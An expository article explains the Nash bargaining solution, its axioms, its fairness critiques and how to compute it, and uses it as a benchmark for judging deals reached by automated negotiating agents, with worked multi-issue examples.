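# The Nash bargaining solution as a fairness benchmark for automated negotiators

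## Negotiations over several issues and the deals they allow

The Nash bargaining solution selects, from all the deals two parties could make, the one with the largest product of their gains over having no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 as an account of what two rational bargainers should expect to get from each other. Computer scientists now also use it to judge whether deals are fair when software agents negotiate on behalf of people and firms. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) notes a growing use of automated negotiation in e-commerce and electricity distribution. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) names the Nash solution as one of two common measures of fairness in the field. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) treats bargaining theory as the "ground truth" for judging what negotiating agents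 agree on.

### Issues, outcomes and utilities

An *issue* is a matter the parties have to settle, such as a price or a delivery date. An *outcome* is a deal that settles every issue, and the *outcome space* is the set of all possible outcomes. *Using the Genius Framework for Running Autonomous Negotiating Parties* (Baarslag, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), the guide to the Genius research platform, uses a laptop as an example. The issues are the make, the hard disk and the monitor. The disk can hold 60, 80 or 120 gigabytes. One outcome is a Dell with an 80-gigabyte disk and a 17-inch monitor.

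The number of possible outcomes grows quickly as issues are added, because any settlement of one issue can be combined with any settlement of the others. Ten prices and five quantities make 50 outcomes. If an issue is divisible, like a sum of money, a party can get any share of it, so there are infinitely many outcomes.

A *utility* is a number for how much a party values an outcome. The most common assumption, according to Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is *additive utility*: the party values its settlement on each issue separately, multiplies each value by a weight for how much the issue matters, and adds up the results. For three issues,

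u = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

where w₁ is the weight of issue 1 and v₁ is the value of what the party gets on it. For a divisible issue, v₁ can simply be the party's share. Additivity is a real restriction. It rules out synergy, as when a left shoe is worth little without the right one.

Researchers often *normalise* utilities so that they run from 0 to 1. In Genius the weights add up to 1, and the platform divides a party's rating of each settlement of an issue by its highest rating on that issue. Suppose a party's favourite make is Apple, which it rates at 0.7, and it rates Dell at 0.4. Then Apple earns the full weight of the "make" issue and Dell earns 0.4/0.7 of it, or about 57%. A party that gets its favourite on every issue has a utility of 1.

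### Taking turns until the deadline

Most two-party experiments use the *alternating-offers protocol*. One agent proposes an outcome, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until one accepts, one leaves or the deadline passes. *Basics*, the introduction to NegMAS, a Python library for building negotiating agents, describes a version for any number of parties as the library's most common protocol. Its sample sessions stop after 50 or 100 rounds. Some scenarios also reduce every utility over time to put pressure on both sides.

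A party's *reservation value* is what it gets if the talks fail. A job applicant with a second offer, for example, has a high reservation value. The two parties' reservation values together form the *disagreement point*, and a rational party rejects any deal worth less to it than its reservation value.

Platforms differ in how they score agents when talks fail. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), the rulebook for a league in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, gives each agent its private reservation value when there is no agreement. In Genius, the reservation value is a threshold for accepting offers, but a party whose talks fail normally scores 0 whatever its threshold. The Nash solution measures each party's gains from the disagreement point, so computing it requires knowing which convention applies.

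### Where joint gains come from

If the parties have one divisible issue and each wants more of it, they can only split it. ANAC includes this case as "split the pie," in which A gets x, B gets 1 − x, and every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Adding a second issue allows trades that benefit both parties only if they weigh the issues differently. In the sample negotiation over price and quantity in NegMAS, the buyer wants a low price and a large quantity, the seller wants the reverse, and both measure the two issues on the same scales. Their utilities add up to the same total in all 50 outcomes, so no swap of a better price for a larger quantity can leave both of them better off.

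Two small negotiations serve as running examples. In both, all issues are divisible, and each party's utility is the sum, over all issues, of its share times its weight for that issue. If the parties fail to agree, both get 0.

**Example 1** has three issues. Their weights are 1, 2 and 3 for A, and 3, 2 and 1 for B.

Suppose A and B begin by splitting every issue in half, which gives each of them a utility of 3. A then gives B a quarter of issue 1 in exchange for a quarter of issue 3. A loses 0.25 on issue 1 and gains 0.75 on issue 3. B has the opposite weights, so it also loses 0.25 and gains 0.75, and both end up with 3.5.

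They can make this swap only if they negotiate both issues together. Chang distinguishes three procedures for bargaining over several issues. In the package-deal procedure, every offer covers all issues. In the simultaneous procedure, the parties settle each issue independently. In the sequential procedure, they take the issues in a fixed order and cannot reopen one they have closed. Two agents that halve each issue in isolation may look even-handed, but in example 1 they would each get less utility than they could have. The running examples therefore assume package deals.

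Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked through a larger case of the same kind. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, so they can only barter, and their utilities are additive. The pen is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill, which makes it easy to trade. Each of the nine goods can end up with either man, so there are 512 possible deals. Nash's rule selects the deal in which Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. The total value of Bill's possessions to him rises from 12 to 24, and the total value of Jack's to him rises from 6 to 11.

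### Deals as points in a plane

**Example 2** has two issues. Their weights are 9 and 1 for A, and 6 and 4 for B. Both parties care more about issue 1, so there is a real conflict over it, but A cares about almost nothing else. There are four ways to hand out the issues whole:

| Issue 1 goes to | Issue 2 goes to | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 |
| A | B | 9 | 4 |
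| B | B | 0 | 10 |
| B | A | 1 | 6 |

Each outcome can be plotted as a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The four deals in the table, (10,0), (9,4), (0,10) and (1,6), are the corners of a parallelogram. Every other way of dividing the issues gives a point on its edges or inside it. The whole parallelogram is the negotiation's *utility set*, the set of utility pairs that the possible outcomes give the two parties.

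The shape comes from how the point moves as A, who holds everything at (10,0), hands over parts of each issue to B. Each tenth of issue 2 that A hands over moves the point 0.1 to the left and 0.4 up. Each tenth of issue 1 moves it 0.9 to the left and 0.6 up. The point can move only in these two directions, and it has to stop in each direction once B holds all of the corresponding issue.

The *Pareto frontier* consists of the outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Here it is made up of the two upper-right edges of the parallelogram, one from (10,0) to (9,4) and the other from (9,4) to (0,10). The frontier bends at (9,4) because B's gain from each unit of utility A gives up depends on the issue. On issue 2, B gains four units. Once A has conceded all of issue 2, only issue 1 is left, where B gains just two-thirds of a unit.

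Splitting both issues evenly gives A and B 5 each, which is at the centre of the parallelogram and well short of the frontier. If A instead takes 60% of issue 1, and B takes the other 40% and all of issue 2, A gets 5.4 and B gets 6.4, so both do better.

When the issues are indivisible, the plot consists of separate dots rather than a filled shape. Nash filled the gaps by allowing lotteries between deals. A coin toss between two deals gives each party an expected utility halfway between what the two deals would give them, so its point lies midway between the two dots.

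### Why an evaluator needs a reference point

Negotiating agents are usually graded by their average utility, which Vente and colleagues call by far the most common measure, but this ignores what the other party gets. Suppose an agent in A's position in example 2 gets 9. It could have kept issue 1 and let B have issue 2, which gives B 4. It could also have kept all of issue 2 and given up a ninth of issue 1, which gives B only two-thirds of a unit. The agent's grade is the same in both cases, but the second deal leaves B more than three units worse off without benefiting A.

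Averages can also hide how an agent behaves. Chang describes a baseline agent, the Hardliner, that always asks for the most it could possibly get. In A's position in example 2, a Hardliner gets 10 from an opponent that concedes everything and 0 from another Hardliner. If it meets the two equally often, it averages 5, the same as an agent that halves both issues every time. Vente and colleagues point out that averages also depend on the scale of each agent's utility function. If one agent's function is ten times another's and they play the same strategy, they make the same decisions, but the first appears to do far better.

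Another common measure is the distance from a deal to the Pareto frontier. It detects wasteful deals but not one-sided ones. The point (10,0) lies on the frontier, yet it gives B exactly what B would have got from no deal. To call that deal unfair, an evaluator has to specify which part of the frontier is fair, and the Nash solution selects a single point on it.

Write uA and uB for the two parties' utilities from an outcome, and dA and dB for their reservation values. The *Nash solution* is the outcome that solves

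maximise (uA − dA)(uB − dB)

among the outcomes with uA ≥ dA and uB ≥ dB. The side condition is necessary because two losses would multiply to a positive number. The quantity to maximise is the *Nash product*, and the utility pair of the winning outcome is the *Nash point*. In example 2, where no deal is worth 0 to both, the Nash product is 0 at (10,0), 25 at the even split and 36 at (9,4). Nash did not simply postulate the product. He derived it from a short list of axioms about how a solution should behave.

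Some works leave out the reservation values and maximise uA · uB. Chang does this harmlessly, because failing to reach a deal is worth 0 in that setting. Vente and colleagues also do it in their general definition, which can pick the wrong deal when the reservation values are not 0. Suppose A and B are splitting a pie of size 1, and A can get 0.4 elsewhere while B can get nothing. The product uA · uB is largest when they split the pie evenly. The product of the gains, (uA − 0.4) · uB, is largest when A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, so that each gains 0.3.

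The evaluator usually has information that the negotiators lack. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. In ANAC's 2024 league, an agent could see its opponent's utility function but not its opponent's reservation value, so it could only estimate the Nash point. The organisers, who also knew the reservation values, ranked the agents once by average utility and once by average distance from the Nash point.

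The Nash solution is easy to confuse with the *Nash equilibrium*, a different idea from the same mathematician. Vente and colleagues write "Nash equilibria" at one point where they mean the Nash solution. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It need not be fair or efficient. Suppose two players each demand a share of a pie, and both get what they asked for if the demands fit within the pie, and nothing otherwise. Demands of 50% and 50% are an equilibrium, but so are 90% and 10%, since either player would lose by asking for more or for less. Another equilibrium is for both to demand the whole pie and get nothing. If each player's utility is the share it gets, the only Nash solution is the even split.

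## What the Nash solution measures

Few people would dispute that an even split is fair when two parties value a pie in the same way. In less symmetrical negotiations, it is less obvious why the fair deal should be the one with the largest product of gains. The argument for that deal rests on the axioms from which Nash derived the product.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash assumed that the two parties are highly rational and equally good at bargaining. His model uses only the utility set and the disagreement point. If a wage negotiation and a divorce settlement share both, they have the same solution in utilities.

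The utilities are the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944, which are derived from a person's choices between lotteries. If a person's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and their best has a utility of 1, a deal has a utility of 0.7 when the person is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, much as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

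Nash also assumed that the utility set is *convex* and *compact*. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Allowing lotteries between deals guarantees this. A compact set is bounded and includes its edge, so some deal attains the largest product. Convexity rules out ties for the largest product. If deals at (1, 4) and (4, 1) tied with a product of 4, a coin toss between them would give each party 2.5, for a product of 6.25.

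In example 2, the largest product is 37.5, at the point (7.5, 5). A keeps five-sixths of issue 1, and B gets the other sixth and all of issue 2.

### The four axioms

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one point from every utility set, given the disagreement point. Nash proved that only one such rule satisfies four axioms. Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018), state these axioms in their modern form.

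*Pareto optimality* means that the rule never picks a point if another available point is better for both parties. Nash's reason was that each party wants as much utility as it can get.

*Symmetry* requires that the parties get equal utilities when their reservation values are equal and the utility set looks the same after they trade places. Nash justified this by the parties' equal bargaining skill, whereas lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London present it as "an obvious fairness property". The first justification concerns how evenly matched bargainers would fare, and the second concerns how an impartial judge would treat them.

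*Invariance* means that the deal does not depend on the scale chosen for each side's utilities. Doubling all of B's utilities doubles the utility B gets from the solution but does not change the deal. Nash did not list this as a separate axiom, because he treated the scales as arbitrary from the start.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the rule to pick the same deal when other deals become unavailable, as long as the disagreement point has not moved. Nash argued that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other deals. That promise shrinks the set of possible deals but gives them no reason to choose a different one.

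This last axiom has drawn the most criticism. Suppose A and B can divide 2 units of utility between them, and they settle on 1 each. A new regulation then caps B's utility at 1. Every deal this rules out was better for B than the one they chose. Under the axiom they still get 1 each, although B now gets its maximum and A gets only half of its own. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson, who asked why the compromise should not move against a party when the lost options were the ones that favoured it. They trace similar arguments to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and Roth in 1979. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A more than B in this example, came out of such criticism.

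### From the axioms to the product

Nash's proof starts by subtracting each party's reservation value from its utilities, which puts the disagreement point at (0, 0). It then divides each party's utilities by what that party gets at the point with the largest product, so that this point becomes (1, 1). Invariance allows both changes. In example 2, this means dividing A's utilities by 7.5 and B's by 5. The corners of the parallelogram, (10, 0), (9, 4), (0, 10) and (1, 6), move to about (1.33, 0), (1.2, 0.8), (0, 2) and (0.13, 1.2).

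The next step is to show that no point in the rescaled set has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose some point (x, y) did. Because the set is convex, it would also contain the point that lies a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) to (x, y). The product there is

(1 + ε(x − 1))(1 + ε(y − 1)) = 1 + ε(x + y − 2) + ε²(x − 1)(y − 1)

If ε is small enough, the last term is negligible next to the positive middle term, so the product would be greater than 1. But 1 is the largest product in the set, so no such point exists. On a graph, the points with a product of 1 form a hyperbola that touches the line uA + uB = 2 at (1, 1). The hyperbola lies on one side of the line and the utility set on the other. In example 2, the coordinates of the four corners add up to about 1.33, 2, 2 and 1.33.

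We can now enclose the utility set in a larger, symmetric set on the same side of the line. In example 2, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) works. Nash used a square with one side on the line, which can also include deals that are worse than no deal for one party. In the triangle, the parties are interchangeable, so by symmetry the solution gives them equal utilities. By Pareto optimality, the solution must be (1, 1), because every other point with equal utilities is worse for both.

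The last step cuts the triangle back to the original utility set. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution. Undoing the change of scales turns it back into (7.5, 5). The same steps work for any convex and compact utility set in which both parties can gain, so a rule that satisfies the four axioms always picks the point with the largest product of gains. Maximising the product also satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies invariance, for example, because multiplying one party's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

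The proof gives little intuition for why the formula is a product. Nakada and Nakamura describe a derivation that makes this clearer. It uses Kenneth Arrow's version of the independence axiom, which applies to rules that can pick several points at once. An efficient, continuous rule satisfies Arrow's axiom exactly when it picks the highest-ranked available points in a single ranking of all utility pairs. Invariance then implies that only ratios matter in this ranking, so a rise in a party's gain from 2 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so the ranking must use a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Symmetry makes the weights equal, and the sum of the two logarithms is the logarithm of the product.

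Nakada and Nakamura doubt that a single complete ranking is always appropriate. Suppose a group cannot decide between an equal deal with low utilities and an unequal deal with a high total, and so accepts either. Then a new deal appears that everyone prefers to the equal one, though its total is lower than the unequal one's. It seems reasonable to drop the old equal deal and keep the other two. Arrow's axiom rules this out, because a group that still accepts the unequal deal must also accept everything that was tied with it. Nakada and Nakamura's alternative, the coarse Nash solutions, can accept a range of deals. An evaluator who shares their doubt would treat the Nash point as one acceptable deal among several.

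### Percentage gains and losses

After the change of scales in the proof, each coordinate is a party's gain as a fraction of its gain at the Nash point. A coordinate of 1.2 means a gain 20% larger. The two coordinates never add up to more than 2, so the two percentage changes never add up to more than zero. In other words, **no move away from the Nash point gives one party a larger percentage gain than the percentage loss it costs the other.**

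In example 2, moving from the Nash point (7.5, 5) to (9, 4) raises A's gain by 20% and lowers B's by 20%. Moving to (10, 0) raises A's gain by a third and reduces B's to zero. At any other point on the frontier, some move passes the test. For example, if A gives up another tenth of issue 1 at (9, 4), A loses 0.9, or 10% of its gain, while B gains 0.6, or 15%. At the Nash point, the same concession lowers A's gain by 12% and raises B's by 12%.

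*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) makes explicit that the percentages refer to gains over the disagreement point, not to total utilities. When the pie has size 1 and A could get 0.4 elsewhere, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. Moving 0.03 from A to B reduces A's total by about 4%, but it reduces A's gain from the deal by 10% and raises B's gain by 10%.

Engineers call this criterion *proportional fairness*. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) mentions its use in allocating bandwidth and timing traffic signals. In *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022) apply it to training one machine-learning model for many users with different data. They note that proportional fairness coincides with the Nash solution when the utility set is convex. Otherwise, there may be no point that passes the percentage test,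 though some point has the largest product.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the criterion protects the worst-off, because the logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani, 2010) describes a practical limit to this protection. 3G wireless base stations used proportional fairness to share a channel among phones, but some users could still end up with unacceptably low utility. Engineers therefore moved the disagreement point by letting users set a minimum rate and maximising the product of the gains above it.

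### No comparison between persons

The proof doesn't require comparing A's utility with B's, or assuming that one unit of utility means as much to A as to B, because percentages of their gains have no units.

By contrast, a rule that maximises the sum of utilities depends on that claim. In example 2, the largest sum is 13, at (9, 4). Doubling B's utilities raises that deal's sum to 17, but giving B everything then has a sum of 20, so the rule selects a different deal, although nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash solution is the same deal on both scales. This is convenient for evaluators, because a platform can normalise utilities in any way without changing the Nash deal, provided it converts the reservation values in the same way.

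Invariance can lead to unequal earnings. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, imagine two people bargaining over 50 poker chips. Suppose both value money in proportion to its amount. If each chip is worth one cent to both players, they get 25 chips each. If each chip is instead worth two cents to the second player, the second player's utilities double. By invariance, they still get 25 chips each, so one player leaves with 25 cents and the other with 50. The usual argument for invariance is that utility scales are arbitrary. That argument does not cover this case, because the second player's utilities doubled only because each chip earns them twice as much money, but the axiom still applies. Anyone who thinks the players should end up with equal money has to reject invariance, and the Nash solution with it.

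### Dividing 100 dollars

The Nash solution also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Suppose two parties divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they fail to agree. Party 1's utility from x dollars is x, and party 2's utility from y dollars is √y. A coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing gives party 1 an expected utility of 50, the same as 50 dollars for certain. It gives party 2 an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain. Party 2 is *risk-averse*, since it would accept much less than the average prize to avoid the gamble.

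The parties will not leave money on the table, so x = 100 − y, and the Nash product is

(100 − y)√y

Its derivative is zero when 100 − y = 2y, so y is 33.33 and x is 66.67. **The more risk-averse party gets half as much money as the other.**

The percentage test shows why. At an even split, moving one dollar from party 2 to party 1 increases party 1's utility by 2%. Party 2 also loses 2% of its money, but only about 1% of its utility, because its utility is the square root of its money. Party 1's percentage gain remains larger than party 2's percentage loss until the split reaches 66.67 and 33.33, where one more dollar would change each party's utility by about 1.5%.

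Under the Nash solution, a party that becomes more risk-averse gets less, and its opponent gets more. Volij and Winter call this one of the most quoted results in the bargaining literature. They point out that the natural explanation, that someone who fears a breakdown will settle for less, is not part of the model, because both the division and the result of disagreement are certain. Alvin Roth's answer was that each party faces a "strategic risk" because it does not know what the other will do. Volij and Winter reply that the probabilities of what the other party will do are outside the model.

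Part of the trouble is that √y represents both an aversion to gambling and the declining value of each additional dollar. Volij and Winter separate the two by using Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which the value of money is proportional to its amount and caution is reflected in how people weigh probabilities. If both parties are risk-averse in this sense, their degree of risk aversion does not affect the Nash solution. If both enjoy risk, a party who comes to enjoy it more gets less, which is the reverse of the usual result.

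The usual result also has exceptions within standard theory. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers risky deals that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a deal, so its risk aversion can help it.

The 66.67 to 33.33 split is hard to defend as fair. If party 2 is cautious because it is poor, it gets less money because of its poverty. The best reply is that the Nash solution divides gains in utility, and that an equal split of money is not inherently fairer when people value money differently. That reply is consistent, but it makes the benchmark depend on the shape of each utility function. In tests of software agents, someone has to choose that shape, and a designer who scores one agent's money by its square root also decides that a fair split gives the opponent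 two-thirds.

### Fairness and threat advantage

Nash asked what rational bargainers should expect, but he also called the answer a "fair bargain". *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a textbook treatment that combines the two readings, in which an arbitrator divides the gains in a way that "fairly" reflects the parties' bargaining strength. Whether such a division is fair depends on where that strength comes from.

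There is a good case for using the Nash solution as a fairness standard. Both parties always gain, and no other deal would make one better off without making the other worse off. The solution treats parties in identical positions the same way, and it does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. It also agrees with common sense in simple cases. For example, Nash showed that if both parties measure utility in money and can pay each other, the solution is to choose the deal with the largest total profit and share that profit equally.

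The main objection is that the solution favours whoever has less to lose from disagreement. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave an early example in a 1954 lecture, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). He set out to arbitrate between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other's playing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), this was the first formal use of game theory by a professional philosopher on a problem in ethics, and it drew on Nash's bargaining problem.

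Suppose the neighbours are dividing up the evenings, and each values an evening of undisturbed playing equally. If they fail to agree, both play every night. The trumpeter still gets 40% of the enjoyment of having every evening alone, but the pianist gets none because the trumpet drowns out the piano. This is the same bargaining problem as the pie in which A could get 0.4 elsewhere, so the Nash solution gives the trumpeter 70% of the evenings. Unlike A, the trumpeter has no outside offer and gets the larger share only because the trumpet is louder.

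John Rawls held that dividing things by "threat advantage" in this way is not a conception of justice. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* counts this as one of his two central objections to modelling the social contract as a Nash bargain. The other is that there are many competing bargaining solutions.

One reply accepts that the solution reflects bargaining power and defends it anyway. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) begins with Rawls's remark that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. If just terms are those rational people would accept for mutual advantage, they have to take account of what each party could get without the others. For example, a job applicant with a good second offer will turn down a salary that ignores it. The argument fits the applicant's case well but the trumpeter's badly, because the trumpeter's alternative to agreement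 is to harm the pianist.

Osborne's lectures suggest a narrower reply, based on a model of offers and counteroffers. In that model, the disagreement point is what the parties get if something outside their control ends the talks, not what either could get by choosing to leave. For example, a rival might publish an invention while its two owners are still arguing over the proceeds. Suppose A can leave the talks over the pie for 0.4, but a breakdown would give both parties nothing. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and the Nash solution is the even split, which A prefers to leaving. On this reading, many outside offers should not shift the benchmark.

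*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* instead changes the starting point. It treats disagreement points as rights that rational agents would choose on moral grounds, which equalises their bargaining power before they divide anything. It then divides the gains by its own "Kantian solution" instead of Nash's rule. An evaluator can also change the starting point and keep Nash's rule. In Braithwaite's case, if the starting point is silence instead of noise, and silence is worth 0 to both neighbours, the Nash solution gives each half the evenings.

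Both of these replies correct the disagreement point, which seems the right place to look for the unfairness. The Nash solution is a standard for sharing the gains from a deal relative to that point, but it does not test whether the point itself is fair. An evaluator who assigns one agent a high reservation value entitles that agent to a better deal. This may be reasonable if the value reflects a real alternative, but if it reflects the power to do damage, the agent has profited from a threat even when the outcome is exactly the Nash point.

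### Unequal weights

Sometimes the parties are not equals to begin with. One may speak for more people, or bargain with more skill. According to Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a version of the Nash solution for such cases in 1972, and Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, gave a much simpler treatment. It drops the symmetry axiom. The *weighted Nash solution* maximises

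(uA − dA)ᵖ (uB − dB)¹⁻ᵖ

where p, between 0 and 1, is A's weight. If p is one-half, this gives the ordinary Nash solution. If both parties value money in proportion to its amount and get nothing without a deal, they divide it in proportion to their weights. With a weight of two-thirds, A gets 66.67 of 100 dollars.

This division is the same as in the example with the risk-averse party because the deal that maximises x√y also maximises its square, x²y. Valuing money at its square root therefore has the same effect as having half the other party's weight, so the division alone doesn't show whether party 2 was risk-averse or had less weight.

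Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, calls the weights "clout" and cites a theorem of Kalai's that explains them. Giving A twice B's weight has the same effect as adding a third party, a copy of A that gets the same utility as A from every deal, and applying the ordinary Nash solution to all three. The extra weight makes sense if A really represents two people. But according to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), a drawback of the Nash solution is that a player can often gain by pretending to be several players.

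Weights are a natural addition when predicting what unequal bargainers will agree on. Using them to judge fairness needs a separate justification, because giving a less skilled negotiator a lower weight would treat its lack of skill as a reason for it to get less. Evaluators also need to choose the weights before seeing the agreement, since they could otherwise justify almost any efficient deal from which both parties gain. In example 2, the deal at (9, 4), where A keeps all of issue 1, is the weighted Nash solution for any weight on A from 0.6 to 0.9.

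## Computing the Nash solution when the possible deals form a polytope

Maximizing a function over infinitely many deals usually takes a numerical search, but the two running examples need only a few lines of arithmetic. Their issues are divisible and their utilities are weighted sums of shares, so each utility set is a polygon, and a simple formula gives the largest Nash product on any edge.

### From shares to a polygon

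In example 1, the weights are 1, 2 and 3 for A, and 3, 2 and 1 for B. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for A's shares of the three issues. Then

uA = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃

uB = 3(1 − x₁) + 2(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃)

Each share can be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible deals fill a cube. Both formulas are linear, so deals on a straight line in the cube give points on a straight line in the utility plane. The utility set is a flattened image of the cube, and each of its corners comes from a corner of the cube, where each issue goes entirely to one party. Six of the cube's eight corners become the corners of a hexagon, and the other two land inside it, at (2, 4) and (4, 2).

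A *polytope* is a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a cube or a hexagon. The sides are called *facets* and the corners are called *vertices*. A polygon's facets are its edges.

Negotiations with more complicated rules can also produce a polygon, as long as the rules are linear. In one example from Vazirani's 2009 paper on two-player games, two pairs of users send data over shared links of limited capacity, and each pair's utility is the amount of data it gets through. The rules can also be linear when the value of an issue falls in steps, such as when the first half is worth more to a party than the second half. *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets* (Hosseini and Vazirani, 2021) expresses such values with a few extra linear constraints. If the value falls smoothly instead, the frontier can be curved, and the shortcuts for polygons then no longer apply.

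### Why solvers use logarithms

Numerical solvers work best on *concave* functions, whose value halfway between two points is never below the average of their values at those points. If no small change to a deal increases a concave function, then no other deal gives it a higher value.

The Nash product is not concave. Gains of (1, 1) have a product of 1 and gains of (3, 3) have a product of 9, for an average of 5, but the product halfway between them, at (2, 2), is only 4. Taking logarithms fixes this. The logarithms of 1 and 9 are 0 and about 2.20, which average 1.10, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Since a larger product always has a larger logarithm, the best deal stays the same. The problem becomes

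maximise log(uA − dA) + log(uB − dB)

with uA and uB given by the formulas above and every share between 0 and 1. Maximising a concave function over a convex set is a *convex program*, and standard software solves such programs reliably. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning (2023)* makes the same switch to logarithms for game-playing agents. Its algorithm repeatedly takes a small step uphill and, if the step leaves the permitted set, returns to the nearest permitted point.

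The logarithms exist only if both gains are positive, so it makes sense to check first that some deal benefits both parties. Vazirani does this with a *linear program*, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist:

maximise t, subject to uA ≥ dA + t and uB ≥ dB + t

If the largest possible t is positive, both parties can gain. Suppose that in example 2, where the weights are 9 and 1 for A and 6 and 4 for B, A could get 8 without a deal and B could get 6. To match these payoffs, A would need at least seven-ninths of issue 1 and B at least a third, even if each got all of issue 2. Those shares add up to more than the whole issue, so no deal can match both payoffs, and the largest t is −0.8. An evaluator should then count a failure to agree as the right result.

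### Building the frontier by sorting

When the parties can divide each issue independently, they can find the whole frontier by sorting. Start with the deal in which A holds everything. Then let A hand the issues to B one at a time, beginning with the issue on which the ratio of A's weight to B's is lowest. In example 1 the ratios are 1/3, 1 and 3, so the issues are already in order:

| A has handed over | A's utility | B's utility |
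|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 |
| issue 1 | 5 | 3 |
| issues 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 |
| everything | 0 | 6 |

These four points are the vertices of the frontier, and straight edges join them.

To see why the order matters, suppose that A still holds some of issue 1 while B holds some of issue 3. A can give B a tenth of issue 1 in return for three-tenths of issue 3. Each share is worth 0.3 to B, so B is no worse off, while A loses 0.1 and gains 0.9. A trade like this is available whenever B holds part of an issue with a higher ratio than one that A holds part of. No such trades remain on the frontier, so A must have all of every issue with a ratio above some cut-off, and B all of every issue with a ratio below it.

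The parties therefore split at most one issue. If two issues have the same ratio, the parties may split both, but they can trade shares of them at a fixed rate until only one is split. Vazirani merges issues with equal ratios into one before starting.

This saves a lot of work because there are 1,024 ways to assign each of ten issues entirely to one of two parties, but the frontier has at most 11 vertices.

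Example 1 uses the weights from Chang's experiments with trained negotiators, which measure how far the agents' deals fall short of this frontier. Chang gives the right equations for the three edges but misprints the ranges in which they hold. The correct version is:

| Edge | Range of A's utility |
|---|---|
| uA/3 + uB = 6 | 0 to 3 |
| uA + uB = 8 | 3 to 5 |
| 3uA + uB = 18 | 5 to 6 |

In Chang's version the inequality signs are reversed, and the last range ends at 1 instead of 6. No utility falls in either of the first two ranges as printed, and the third covers utilities from 1 to 5. At uA = 4, the third equation would give B a utility of 6, but B can get at most 4 from a deal that gives A 4.

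### The best point on an edge

Write y₁ and y₂ for the gains of A and B over their reservation values. Every edge of the frontier lies on a line of the form

y₁ + αy₂ = β

The exchange rate α is the utility A gives up for each unit B gains along that edge. β is the gain A would have if the line were extended to where B's gain is zero.

On this line, y₂ equals (β − y₁)/α, so the Nash product is y₁(β − y₁)/α. It is zero when y₁ is 0 and again when y₁ is β. In between it follows a parabola, with its peak exactly halfway:

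y₁ = β/2 and y₂ = β/(2α)

The edge covers only part of the line, so this peak may lie beyond one of its ends. If the peak is on the edge, it is the Nash point of the entire utility set, because a convex set lies wholly on one side of the line through any of its edges. Let a₁ and a₂ be A's gains at the two ends of the edge, with a₁ the smaller. Vazirani's facet test is that the edge contains the Nash point exactly when

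a₁/β ≤ 1/2 ≤ a₂/β

For the weighted Nash solution, A's weight p takes the place of 1/2.

In example 1, the edge from (6, 0) to (5, 3) has α = 1/3 and β = 6. Its range is 5/6 to 1, which does not include 1/2. The next edge, from (5, 3) to (3, 5), has α = 1 and β = 8. Its range is 3/8 to 5/8, which includes 1/2, so the Nash point is on this edge, at (4, 4). A gets all of issue 3, B gets all of issue 1, and they split issue 2 equally. The Nash product is 16, compared with 9 if they split every issue equally.

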